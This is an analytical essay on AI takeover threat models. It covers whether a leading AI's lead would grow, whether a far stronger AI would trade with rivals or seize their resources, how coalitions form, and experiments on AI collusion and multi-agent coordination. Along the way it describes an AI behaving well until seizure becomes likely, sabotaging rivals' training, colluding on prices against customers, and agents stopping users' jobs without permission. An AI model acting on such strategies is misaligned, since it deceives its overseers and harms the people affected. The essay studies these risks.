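The essay concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. The predictions on which he did best matter most for whether improvements spread from one AI to others. In 2008, AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to stay within that AI. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they have in most technologies. They have largely converged on the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text in every lab that learns of it.

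Several readers disagreed with the verdict on exchanging knowledge. One pointed out that developers usually train a new language model from scratch because they can't just add what another model knows. Others replied that researchers can combine two models' abilities by averaging their internal numbers, although this works only if the models share a starting point and their early training. A cruder method is to train one model on another's answers, which hobbyists were already doing with GPT-4. A rival could use this method to narrow a lead without the leader's cooperation, as long as it had access to the leader's product.

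The evidence on computing power supports Hanson's wider view less clearly. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Instead, according to a comment by the essay's author, the computing used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while algorithms became about 44 times more efficient on one common measure. A small team with a secret insight is therefore unlikely to win in the way Yudkowsky imagined. But the need for so much computing also favours the few companies that can afford enormous data centres.

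Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning had turned out differently from what he had told Hanson. Systems such as GPT-3 had simpler designs than he expected and could do a wider range of things. He thinks the outcome was even further from Hanson's view than his own prediction was, because he believes Hanson expected AIs to need separate training for each subject. The essay's search of the debate found no clear prediction of this kind. Yudkowsky also accepted that recent results had taken huge amounts of computing, but blamed this on the limits of human researchers, who hadn't found better methods. If he is right, an AI that did find them could gain a large lead without buying more chips.

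### How to recognise a self-sustaining lead

The diffusion model can also describe a lead that feeds itself. Suppose the leader's extra growth comes entirely from being ahead, so that g = c(R − 1), where c measures how much extra growth each unit of lead provides. The equation becomes

dR/dt = R × (c − d) × (R − 1)

If c is greater than d, any lead grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. If c is less than d, any lead closes. Suppose a leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rivals. If d is 1, being ahead must add more than 0.5 to the leader's annual growth rate, or the rivals will catch up. If better secrecy reduces d to 0.1, anything above 0.05 is enough. Slower diffusion could therefore make a lead self-sustaining without any breakthrough in AI.

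A widening ratio wouldn't prove this had happened, because the ratio also widens when every lab speeds up equally. A better sign would be a lead that grew when measured in months. If the second lab took three months to match one generation of models, six months to match the next and a year to match the one after that, the leader would be gaining more from its position than its rivals could recover. The comparison would have to include unreleased models, because a company could hide a growing lead by selling only its older ones.

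Faster growth at one company isn't enough to show that its lead is self-sustaining either. Ord warns that monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20 percent, then 30 percent could look like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every date. He suggests requiring the leading labs to report how long their training cycles take. If the leader's cycles kept getting shorter while its rivals' didn't, that would be early evidence of a self-sustaining lead. A rise in the leader's share of the world's computing power would also be early evidence, if the leader were paying for it with money its better AIs had earned.

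By December 2026, the public evidence suggested that an early lead was more likely to close than to grow. First place had just changed hands in less than two weeks, and two labs had proved the same famous theorem at almost the same time. The strongest evidence that a lead would grow is that Anthropic's research has sped up and the company has tried to keep the reasons secret. Similar investigations at OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic is gaining on them or all three are speeding up at a similar rate.

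## Whether a far stronger AI would trade with rivals or seize what they have

If one AI's lead did keep growing, the AI would eventually be strong enough to choose between buying what its rivals have and taking it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this choice at the end of November 2008. In a post called "Total Tech Wars", Hanson complained that people too readily describe a new technology as a war that one side must win. Yudkowsky replied with a small table of payoffs for an "unfriendly" AI that has just gained a decisive lead:

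| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Share technology and trade | 10 |
| Take over the universe | 1,000 |

The payoffs are illustrative and measure how much the AI values each outcome, not how much it owns. Yudkowsky expected the AI to choose the payoff of 1,000. The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", he added the conditions that other things are equal and that the AI has not already bound itself by a treaty.

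### Hanson's reply

Hanson defined a total war as one in which a side believes that its opponent wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that whatever one side gains the other loses. That side therefore refuses to cooperate and puts everything into growing and fighting. Because the belief can be self-fulfilling, careless talk about AI could help start such a war. The war could go on for a long time without any shooting, because a side may grow quietly and turn its wealth into weapons only at the end.

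Hanson's example was computer copies of human brains, the most disruptive technology he expected. If one group made the last breakthrough needed to create them when computers were already much cheaper than human workers, it could become very rich. A group that believed it was in a total war might spend the money on gaining an overwhelming military advantage. A group that only wanted profits would take business from its rivals but leave them their property. Hanson pointed out that most conflicts in our society take place "within systems of peace and property", where winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they gain. Firms are also willing to depend on one another because they expect other firms to do the same.

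This explains how peace can last among parties of similar strength, but it doesn't show that peace would survive one of them suddenly becoming far stronger. Hanson himself quoted Carl Shulman, who very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a breakthrough in the hands of a private firm. Whoever held the breakthrough might therefore fear that somebody else would seize it, even if they wanted only to trade.

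When Yudkowsky pressed him, Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight. But he objected that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly", and that an AI could have odd goals without believing it was in a total war. Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total war" because a winner-take-all technology only gives somebody the option of taking over and need not lead to combat. Hanson thought it made little difference to the losers whether they were shot or left to starve.

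He ended with the example of a person about to step on an ant. The person hardly needs to try, but could be "in for a world of hurt" if they announce the plan and badly underestimate the ant. Yudkowsky's table has no row for an AI that makes this mistake.

### Adding the chance of failure

Suppose an attempt to take over succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt costs the AI L units. Seizure is better on average than a certain 10 units from trade if

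1,000p − L(1 − p) > 10

which is the same as

p > (10 + L) / (1,000 + L).

| Cost of a failed attempt, L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

In the first row, an AI that fails loses only the trade it gave up. The threat of retaliation adds to that loss, so it can restrain an AI even when trade is worth very little. Better trade has a much weaker effect unless it is worth a large fraction of what the AI could take. If a failed attempt would lose the AI 1,000, doubling the value of trade from 10 to 20 raises the chance of success it needs to make seizure worthwhile only from 50.5 to 51 percent. Raising the value of trade to 500 would bring that chance to 75 percent.

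An AI could also trade now and seize later. Hanson noted that gambling reduces the chance of winning for a side that is already ahead. Suppose a successful seizure would gain the AI 1,000 units, a failed one would lose it 1,000, and its chance of success will rise from 60 percent this year to 95 percent next year. The expected gain from an attempt is 200 units this year and 900 next year, so a patient AI would trade for another year. Its good behaviour during that year would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

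The choice also depends on how much the AI values having more. Suppose Yudkowsky's figures are amounts of resources, so that trade gives the AI 10 units and conquest gives it 1,000, and that a failed attack leaves it with one. An AI that values every unit equally would need a 0.9 percent chance of success to prefer attacking. One that values each tenfold increase equally would need a chance of one in three, because conquest is three tenfold increases above failure and trade is one. An AI that is fully satisfied with 10 units has no reason to attack.

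Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would leave others alone just because their share was tiny. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimates that an AI capturing the Sun's output would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by letting sunlight through to the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. The small size of the sum would not be enough to make him pay. But rich people do give far more than $77 to causes they care about, so an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare the sunlight.

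### What comparative advantage leaves out

Because of comparative advantage, even a much stronger AI can gain more by trading with a weaker one than by leaving it alone. But a reader of *Comparative advantage and AI* pointed out that one side might do better still by killing the other and taking its property.

In the earlier example of two AIs that make programs and chip designs, trade gained the strong AI two programs a day. Suppose it instead seizes the weak AI's computer and runs an equally productive copy of itself there. The copy can write 20 programs a day. Trade could never match this, because even if the weak AI gave away all four designs it can produce in a day, it would save the strong AI only the time needed to write eight programs.

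Seizure becomes more attractive relative to trade as the gap between the two AIs grows. If the strong AI becomes a thousand times more productive at both tasks, the captured computer is worth 20,000 programs a day, while four free designs are still worth only eight programs. Seizure loses this advantage if the computer is useless without its owner, or if capturing it takes more resources than it can produce.

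*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same objection about people, that nobody has to pay workers they can force to work or buy what they can take. Yudkowsky's example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. An AI might similarly value its rivals' power stations and chip factories more than anything the rivals could make with them.

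### The jungle economy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which goods change hands only by seizure. Agents are ranked by strength, the ranking is fixed and known to everyone, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds without losing anything in the process. The outcome depends on what agents want and how strong they are. In a market, it depends instead on what they want and what they own at the start, and goods change hands only if both sides agree.

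Suppose three AIs compete for 100 units of computing power, and each can use at most 45. The strongest takes 45, the second takes 45, and the weakest gets the remaining 10. This is an equilibrium because the two stronger AIs have no use for more, and the weakest can't take any from them. The result would be the same if the weakest AI had owned all 100 units at the start, whereas in a market it could have kept them or sold them at a price it accepted.

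Under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists often praise markets for this property, but the weak can lose nearly everything in an efficient outcome, so efficiency does not protect them. Rubinstein describes the article as a way to expose the unspoken message of economics courses.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the limit on what each agent can use prevents one agent from taking everything. Without that limit, they acknowledge, the strongest agent gets all the resources. An AI like Gans's, which always wants more paperclips, has no such limit. The model also assumes that the strong lose nothing by using force and that the weak can't form alliances. Either assumption could be false for AIs.

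Production is also a problem in the jungle. Piccione notes that it is unclear how firms would operate without defined ownership, and the strong may use up materials in ways that leave less for everyone else. People also have little reason to make things they expect to lose. An AI that wanted its rivals to go on inventing and building might therefore let them keep part of the proceeds. It would have less reason to do so if it could do their work itself.

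### Why a stronger AI might keep trading

*Paths to singleton* gives two main reasons why strong people and countries don't take everything from weak ones. Conquest uses up a lot of resources, and the most valuable resource is often the conquered people themselves, who are worth much less as slaves. Both reasons could fail for AIs. An AI that was far enough ahead might conquer its rivals using few resources, and could then run copies of itself on their computers. It might not even have to fight, since a weaker party that knows it would lose can hand over its goods without resisting, as Rubinstein points out.

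A weaker AI could discourage conquest by altering its hardware or software to become useless if captured. The attacker would then gain nothing from an attack, though it might still threaten one to extort payment. A rival that provides a large share of the leader's trade also has some protection, because the leader would lose that trade by conquering it.

Laws can protect strong parties as well as weak ones, since a rich company has a great deal to lose if contracts and property rights are no longer enforced. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that any small player among many has an interest in upholding the shared rules, because those rules let it benefit from everyone else's work. This argument applies to an AI with 5 percent of the world's resources, but an AI stronger than all the others combined wouldn't need the law to protect it from them.

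Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how human elites could lose their interest in such rules. Feudal lords protected their peasants partly because they couldn't grow their own food. Later elites accepted democracy and welfare partly because they needed workers and feared strikes and riots. If AIs and robots could do the work and suppress the unrest, their owners might lose both reasons, and their power to set prices could grow into a power to seize other people's property. Carvalho presents this catastrophe as unlikely, and he writes about people who own AIs rather than AIs that rob one another. But rules between AIs could fail for the same reason if the strongest no longer needed anything from the rest.

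An AI known for seizing assets would also lose trade. Suppose an AI trades with 20 others and earns 10 units a year from each. It could seize one partner's assets for a single gain of 300 units. If the other 19 then refused to trade with it, it would lose 200 units a year, which would cancel the gain after 18 months. The victim's friends might also attack the AI before it could seize their assets. But if the AI could seize the assets of all 20 at once, it would gain 6,000 units, as much as from 30 years of trade, and nobody would be left to punish it. Reputation is therefore a better defence against theft from one partner at a time than against a sudden takeover.

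Collective punishment has a similar weakness. *Paths to singleton* notes that if the others need time to recover what an AI has stolen, a strong enough thief could use the stolen resources to defend itself. It also warns that a weak AI that specialises in fighting might defeat a stronger one that has neglected its defences. Every AI would then have to devote some resources to protection, even if all of them preferred to trade. Yudkowsky expected a world of many powers to waste huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence, which he saw as a serious flaw. The need for defence makes it less worthwhile for the leader to leave its rivals in place.

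### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger attacker because the defender only has to ensure that even a victorious attacker would lose more than it gained. An AI that relies on ordinary data centres and power lines could lose them in a nuclear war. If a failed attack would therefore lose it 10,000 units, the AI would need a 91 percent chance of success, so it would probably have to be nearly certain that it could stop the missiles.

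The same weapons could make the period before a takeover more dangerous. Foresight Institute argues that if a country believes a rival will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to destroy that rival first. That belief could lead to an attack even if a takeover were impossible. An AI that knew its rivals were thinking this way might hide its progress, promise not to use its advantage, or attack sooner than it had planned.

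The nuclear precedent fits best when the attacker is a country, or an AI whose computers are all in one country. A government would have to bomb its allies, and perhaps its own cities, to destroy an AI with copies in twenty countries. A threat to answer small thefts with nuclear war is also hard to believe. If an AI took over one poorly defended data centre a week, each theft might seem too small to justify a war, and by the time the total was large enough, the AI might be able to disable the weapons.

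### Colonial conquest

Carvalho considers colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for the catastrophe he describes. He is thinking mainly of social collapse. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked religious and economic customs, and many societies could no longer sustain ways of life that were thousands of years old. United States history is more useful on the choice between trade and seizure, because its treaties show how the terms changed as one side grew stronger.

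*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) shows that the new republic had good reasons to buy land. It had little money and no standing army, and it feared that Indigenous nations would side with European powers. Those nations arguably had the stronger forces, and their bows were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload. By 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson complained that a war on behalf of a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

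The balance then shifted as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues find that even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made an Indigenous nation more likely to give up land in a given decade. The language of the treaties became harsher over the same century. The United States treated Indigenous nations as sovereign in 1790, but in 1831 the Supreme Court called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation", and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with any Indigenous nation.

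California shows how little a bargain could be worth by then. In 1851, more than 100 Native nations signed 18 treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres in exchange for keeping about 8.5 million and receiving other rights and resources. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army couldn't have kept miners out.

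The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney called this kind of choice "raid or trade" in a 1994 article. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarises their rule that the outcome depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating, so better weapons on one side make fighting more likely. The history of the US government's dealings with Native Americans roughly fits this rule. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. One explanation is that the government established a standing army in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but now the army could fight for them. An AI might also be more likely to seize resources if it could get a government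 to do the fighting and bear the losses.

The United States acquired much Indigenous land by means somewhere between trade and seizure. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for the land. A far stronger AI could do the same, buying what it wanted at prices its rivals didn't dare refuse. Its takeover might then look like a long series of legal sales. The University of Michigan's *Loss of historical lands leaves Indigenous nations in the US more vulnerable* (2021) reports researchers' finding that Indigenous nations in the United States had lost 98.9 percent of their historical land. That total includes land they gave up by treaty, so trade offers little protection against losing nearly everything if one side can dictate the terms.

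The precedent fits AI best where the stronger side wants things it can use without their owners. Settlers could farm land after removing its inhabitants, just as an AI could run its own software on a captured computer. But the United States wasn't a single agent. Congress authorised the army to remove illegal settlers in 1807, but the government rarely used the power, and the settlers later gained enough votes to have their claims legalised. An AI with full control of its copies could break a treaty much faster than the United States did, but it could also keep a treaty even if its copies would gain from breaking it.

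Indigenous nations also had no weapon that could destroy Washington, whereas an AI might face rivals with nuclear missiles. For a time, Indigenous nations' main protection was competition among the colonial powers. When France gave up its claims to land west of the Allegheny Mountains in 1763, the nations there lost a counterweight to Britain, and later to the United States. Weaker AIs might likewise get good terms while several strong AIs competed for their help, and much worse terms once only one strong AI was left.

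## Whether rival AIs would restrain a leader or combine with it

Weaker AIs that expect bad terms from a single dominant AI have a reason to stop it while they still can. An AI with 40 percent of the world's power might defeat any one of its rivals but lose to all of them together. Risk players often gang up on whoever is winning, and European states repeatedly formed coalitions against Napoleon.

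Rivals could unite against a leader without going to war, by pooling their research, refusing to sell the leader chips, or promising to defend one another's data centres. A short lead makes this easier, because no rival is far behind and together they may be well ahead of the leader. If long training cycles and an eventual levelling off limit growth, as Ord expects, the rivals will also have more time to unite.

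The balance could fail if the leader grew too fast for its rivals to organise against it. It could also fail without the rivals noticing, if the leader broke into their computers and planted small errors in the models they were training. The rivals might blame their own engineers for the poor results. An AI could even end up with nearly everything without defeating its rivals on Earth, if it kept them from launching spacecraft for long enough to claim most of the resources beyond Earth.

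### Three AIs with 40, 35 and 25 percent

Suppose three AIs hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of all power. The stronger side wins any fight, and the winners divide the loser's resources in proportion to their own power.

| Outcome | Leader | Middle AI | Smallest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fights | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Middle and smallest defeat the leader | 0 | 58 | 42 |
| Leader and smallest defeat the middle AI | 62 | 0 | 38 |
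| Leader and middle defeat the smallest AI | 53 | 47 | 0 |

The middle and smallest AIs each do best by allying against the leader. To win over the smallest AI, the leader could offer it half of the middle AI's resources, which would leave the smallest with 42.5. But the middle AI could then make a better offer, and the bidding could go on indefinitely.

But the smallest AI could be pushed out later, like the conspirators in Bostrom's argument. If it helps defeat the leader, its ally will hold 58 percent and can take the rest. Siding with the leader is no safer for it, and the middle AI has the same reason not to join the leader. So if none of the AIs can trust an ally's promises, all three survive.

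Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, prove a general version of this result. When the stronger side can expel the weaker one, a group of two is almost never stable, because one member is usually stronger than the other. A group of three is stable unless one member is disproportionately powerful. A group of four roughly equal members isn't stable, because three of them can expel the fourth and form a stable group themselves. The next stable sizes are seven and fifteen. On this theory, a group of five or six similar AIs would shrink to three, but not to one.

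The theory takes each party's power as fixed, but an AI leader's power might be growing. If it rises by 20 percent a year relative to the other two combined, the leader will outweigh them both in a little over two years. Until then, the two can protect themselves with a purely defensive pact, which gives neither ally a new advantage over the other because no resources change hands. After that, the pact would no longer protect them, so they may have to attack early, which again raises the problem of what the survivors would do to each other.

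As the deadline approaches, the smallest AI might do better by siding with the leader. Suppose it will have 30 units if it resists and wins, and 5 if it resists and loses. The leader promises to let it keep 20 units if it changes sides, but the smallest AI gets nothing if the leader breaks the promise.

| Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Chance of winning needed to make resistance worthwhile |
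|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% |

A leader that can make believable promises is therefore harder to unite against. Trust would help the two weaker AIs keep their pact, but it would also help the leader divide them. This complicates the common hope that AIs will keep the peace because they can trust one another more than people do.

International relations scholars have names for these choices. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models' foreign-policy advice, defines balancing as building up strength or joining alliances in response to a rising power. Bandwagoning means siding with that power, and buck-passing means leaving others to oppose it. Prussia tried buck-passing in 1805, staying neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. It fought him the next year and lost badly. AIs might make the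 same mistake, particularly if companies hide their best models and nobody is sure who is ahead.

### Alliances in a conquest game

Researchers have barely tested whether AIs would unite against a leader. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says that research on how language models form coalitions is conspicuously absent, although there is plenty of work on two-player games.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, came fairly close to testing this with a conquest game based on Risk. Four players competed for 12 territories. Each had a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to succeed won. Players could make private deals but were free to break them. The AI players came from six models, and 40 people also played against them.

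The AIs kept about 70 percent of their agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 78 percent, and the people kept 65 percent. Deals mattered, because the AIs' win rate fell from 22 percent to 12 percent when they couldn't negotiate, and to 17 percent when their instructions limited them to one partner. It rose to 33 percent when the researchers told them to deceive others where necessary.

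An agreement that holds 70 percent of the time is useful in a board game but a poor basis for disarming. The experiment also isn't a direct test of balancing, because players could see only the territories they held or bordered and often couldn't tell who was about to win.

### Promises that AIs could check

AIs might be able to make much firmer promises than these, because a program could show another program its code, while a person can't prove what they intend to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays any other program, they get 3 points each. A player who switches to a different program while the other doesn't gets 1 at most. Game theorists call this a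 program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can use code in this way. They gave models 239 programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed the comments and informative program names.

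They then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to cooperate honestly, some to deceive, and some only to score as many points as possible. The researchers used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that cared only about points displaced both other types.

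So readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. These programs were also short scripts, which are far easier to read than a neural network. Even if another AI could read the network, the owner might show it one network and run another. Checking a promise would require access to the rival's computers as well as its code.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting self-interested AIs to cooperate. They had six models play four games like the prisoner's dilemma and told each model to maximise its own points. The scale below runs from 0, if everyone betrays, to 100, if everyone cooperates.

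| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One game, no help | 7 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behaviour | 23 to 32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80 |

When the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards the most successful models, the scores for repeated games, mediators and contracts all rose to 99 or 100. This suggests that selfish AIs can learn to cooperate very well under the right rules.

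But the software running the experiment enforced the contracts and carried out the mediator's decisions. Among real AIs, somebody would have to make the leader keep its agreements, and an authority strong enough to do that everywhere would be close to Bostrom's singleton. Cooperation in repeated games needs no enforcer, but it depends on each player expecting to meet the other again, and an AI that is about to eliminate its partner doesn't expect that.

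### Merging instead of fighting

If AIs could make binding agreements, they might go beyond treaties and jointly build a single AI to control all the resources. Suppose the three AIs have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the power, and a war among them would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources. If the winner took the remaining 80 units and each AI's chance of winning equaled its share of power, they could expect 32, 28 and 20 units. If they instead built one AI that divided all the resources in proportion to their original power, they would get 40, 35 and 25. All three would do better than by fighting, and the result would be a singleton without a war.

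The waste that Yudkowsky fears in a world of many powers therefore gives those powers a reason to merge. The more a war would destroy, the more they would save by merging. They would also free the resources that permanent defence would take up.

The merged AI would need a goal. The simplest method is to add up its founders' goals with a weight for each. If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies two founders, the new AI maximises

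w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

and the founders bargain over the weights w₁ and w₂. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that fixed weights generally leave both founders worse off than they could be if they have different beliefs.

Suppose two AIs plan to share 100 units equally. One thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a mine contains copper, and the other thinks the chance is 20 percent. They could agree instead that whichever is right gets 80 units and the other gets 20. Each now expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 units, so both prefer the new deal to the equal split. The best AI they could merge into would therefore shift its priorities, as it learned more about the world, toward those of whichever of the two had made better predictions.

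A merger between equals could therefore end with one founder's goal counting for very little. The loser would want to leave, so the merger would last only if neither founder could undo it. The founders would also have to agree on how strong each was at the start. Each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and many wars have begun because two sides disagreed about who would win.

All of this is theory. No one has run an experiment in which powerful AIs merge their goals, and it would be hard to run one because goals are difficult to locate inside a neural network. The evidence that AIs combine comes from much more limited forms of cooperation.

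### How AI sellers keep prices high

Rival sellers can cooperate by keeping their prices high, even if they never speak to each other. Economists had already found that pricing programs using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, could learn to do this after long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would do it without that training.

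In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but it couldn't send messages. Each copy was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate with its competitor. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions.

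Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. One included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher with the other, which only repeated the importance of profit, and the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding one, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices, which made price cuts less attractive.

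This kind of cooperation breaks down fairly easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments with the model DeepSeek-R1 that varied the sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
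| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The pair of unequal models is especially relevant to a world with a leading AI. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, so the difference in ability didn't end their cooperation and may have made it more stable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing different language models doesn't change the average amount of collusion, but it changes which seller sets the price and which one profits.

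The number of sellers matters more. Two or three companies' models might cooperate where five would compete, and the cost of training could keep the number of leading models small. But a high price is easy to agree on, because each seller can see what the other charges and respond in the next round, and neither can destroy the other. These experiments are good evidence that AIs can cooperate at their customers' expense, but only weak evidence that they would merge or share control of the world.

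### Separate agents and a shared one

AIs might also combine because they work better as one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents, each serving a different person, with a single agent serving everyone. The users wanted different things from a limited supply, whereas the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues involved copies working for one owner on one job.

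The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In one setting, between 4 and 16 scientists had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
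| Separate agents that couldn't | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did.

The separate agents also did worse when they arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often ordered before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun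 without the block.

These results make it less likely that rival AIs would easily balance a leader's power. Agents that can't share a computing budget sensibly may also be slow to organise against a leader, and the tendency to do nothing in large groups looks a lot like buck-passing. Rivals that coordinate this poorly also have a reason to hand shared decisions to one common agent.

But the agents often needed only better rules. In a simulated clinic with Opus 5, separate agents found appointments for urgent patients in 71 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the single agent. After Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives and to act on what they heard from other callers, they succeeded in 95 percent. In the computing setting, a team leader told to put the most valuable work first helped groups of four and eight agents do better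 than the single agent. Rivals could therefore get many of the benefits of a common agent without merging, if they all accepted the same rules or team leader.

### What humans would gain from many AIs

If Hanson is right that AIs would depend on one another too much for any one of them to take over, people might still lose control to many of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that many AIs can disempower people as surely as one can. The AIs wouldn't need a common plan. They could trade and compete with one another under stable rules that gave people no say, much as European empires competed with one another while ruling other continents.

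Wu thinks people would nevertheless be safer with many AIs than with one, and compares the two in three cases. In the worst case, the AIs don't care about people. A single AI could exterminate humanity whenever it liked, but if there were many, some might prevent this because they expected the extermination to help their rivals. In the best case, all the AIs want to help, but one might misunderstand what people want and, for example, try to make them happy with drugs. Other AIs could stop it and repair the damage, whereas nobody could correct a single ruling AI. In the middle case, some AIs support people and others don't, so people could ally with the friendly ones.

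The most convincing argument for having many powerful AIs is that if no single AI controls everything, people can learn from a badly designed one and build the next one better. Defenders of this view can also point out that some of the worst disasters of the last century happened where one person or party had too much power. But as more groups have powerful AIs, there are more chances for one of them to build a weapon or start a war. The defences that stop a dangerous AI from taking over would also stop a trustworthy AI from removing the dangerous one.

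Wu's worst case depends on the AIs remaining rivals. If they can make binding agreements, they might divide up what people own. If they can't, a war between them could kill people neither side wanted to harm. Rivalry protects people best when at least one side needs their help.

Competition might not even keep AIs useful to their owners. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity. Firms use machines whose software divides their output between new machines and goods for people. The new machines inherit this software, but sometimes a small error produces a machine that builds slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods. Its descendants then multiply faster than the others, even if none of them wants to.

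If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, machines with the error die out, because they are worth less and firms use fewer of them. But if buyers can judge the software only from imperfect measurements of what the machine produces, small errors persist. An error one-tenth as large gives the machine about one-tenth of the advantage in multiplying, but the market's penalty shrinks much more, perhaps to one-hundredth. The advantage of a small enough error therefore always exceeds the penalty. As such errors accumulate, the economy moves towards the only stable outcome, in which machines make only more machines and people still own everything but consume nothing.

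The result doesn't establish how soon this would happen. If an error gave some machines an extra 0.1 percent of growth in each generation, and a generation lasted a month, their numbers would take about 58 years to double relative to ordinary machines. Owners would have time to notice that they were getting fewer goods, and governments could inspect or ban the software. The model leaves out such measures, so it doesn't show that people would end up with nothing, only that competition between firms isn't enough to protect them, even if no AI ever becomes dominant and nobody breaks the law.
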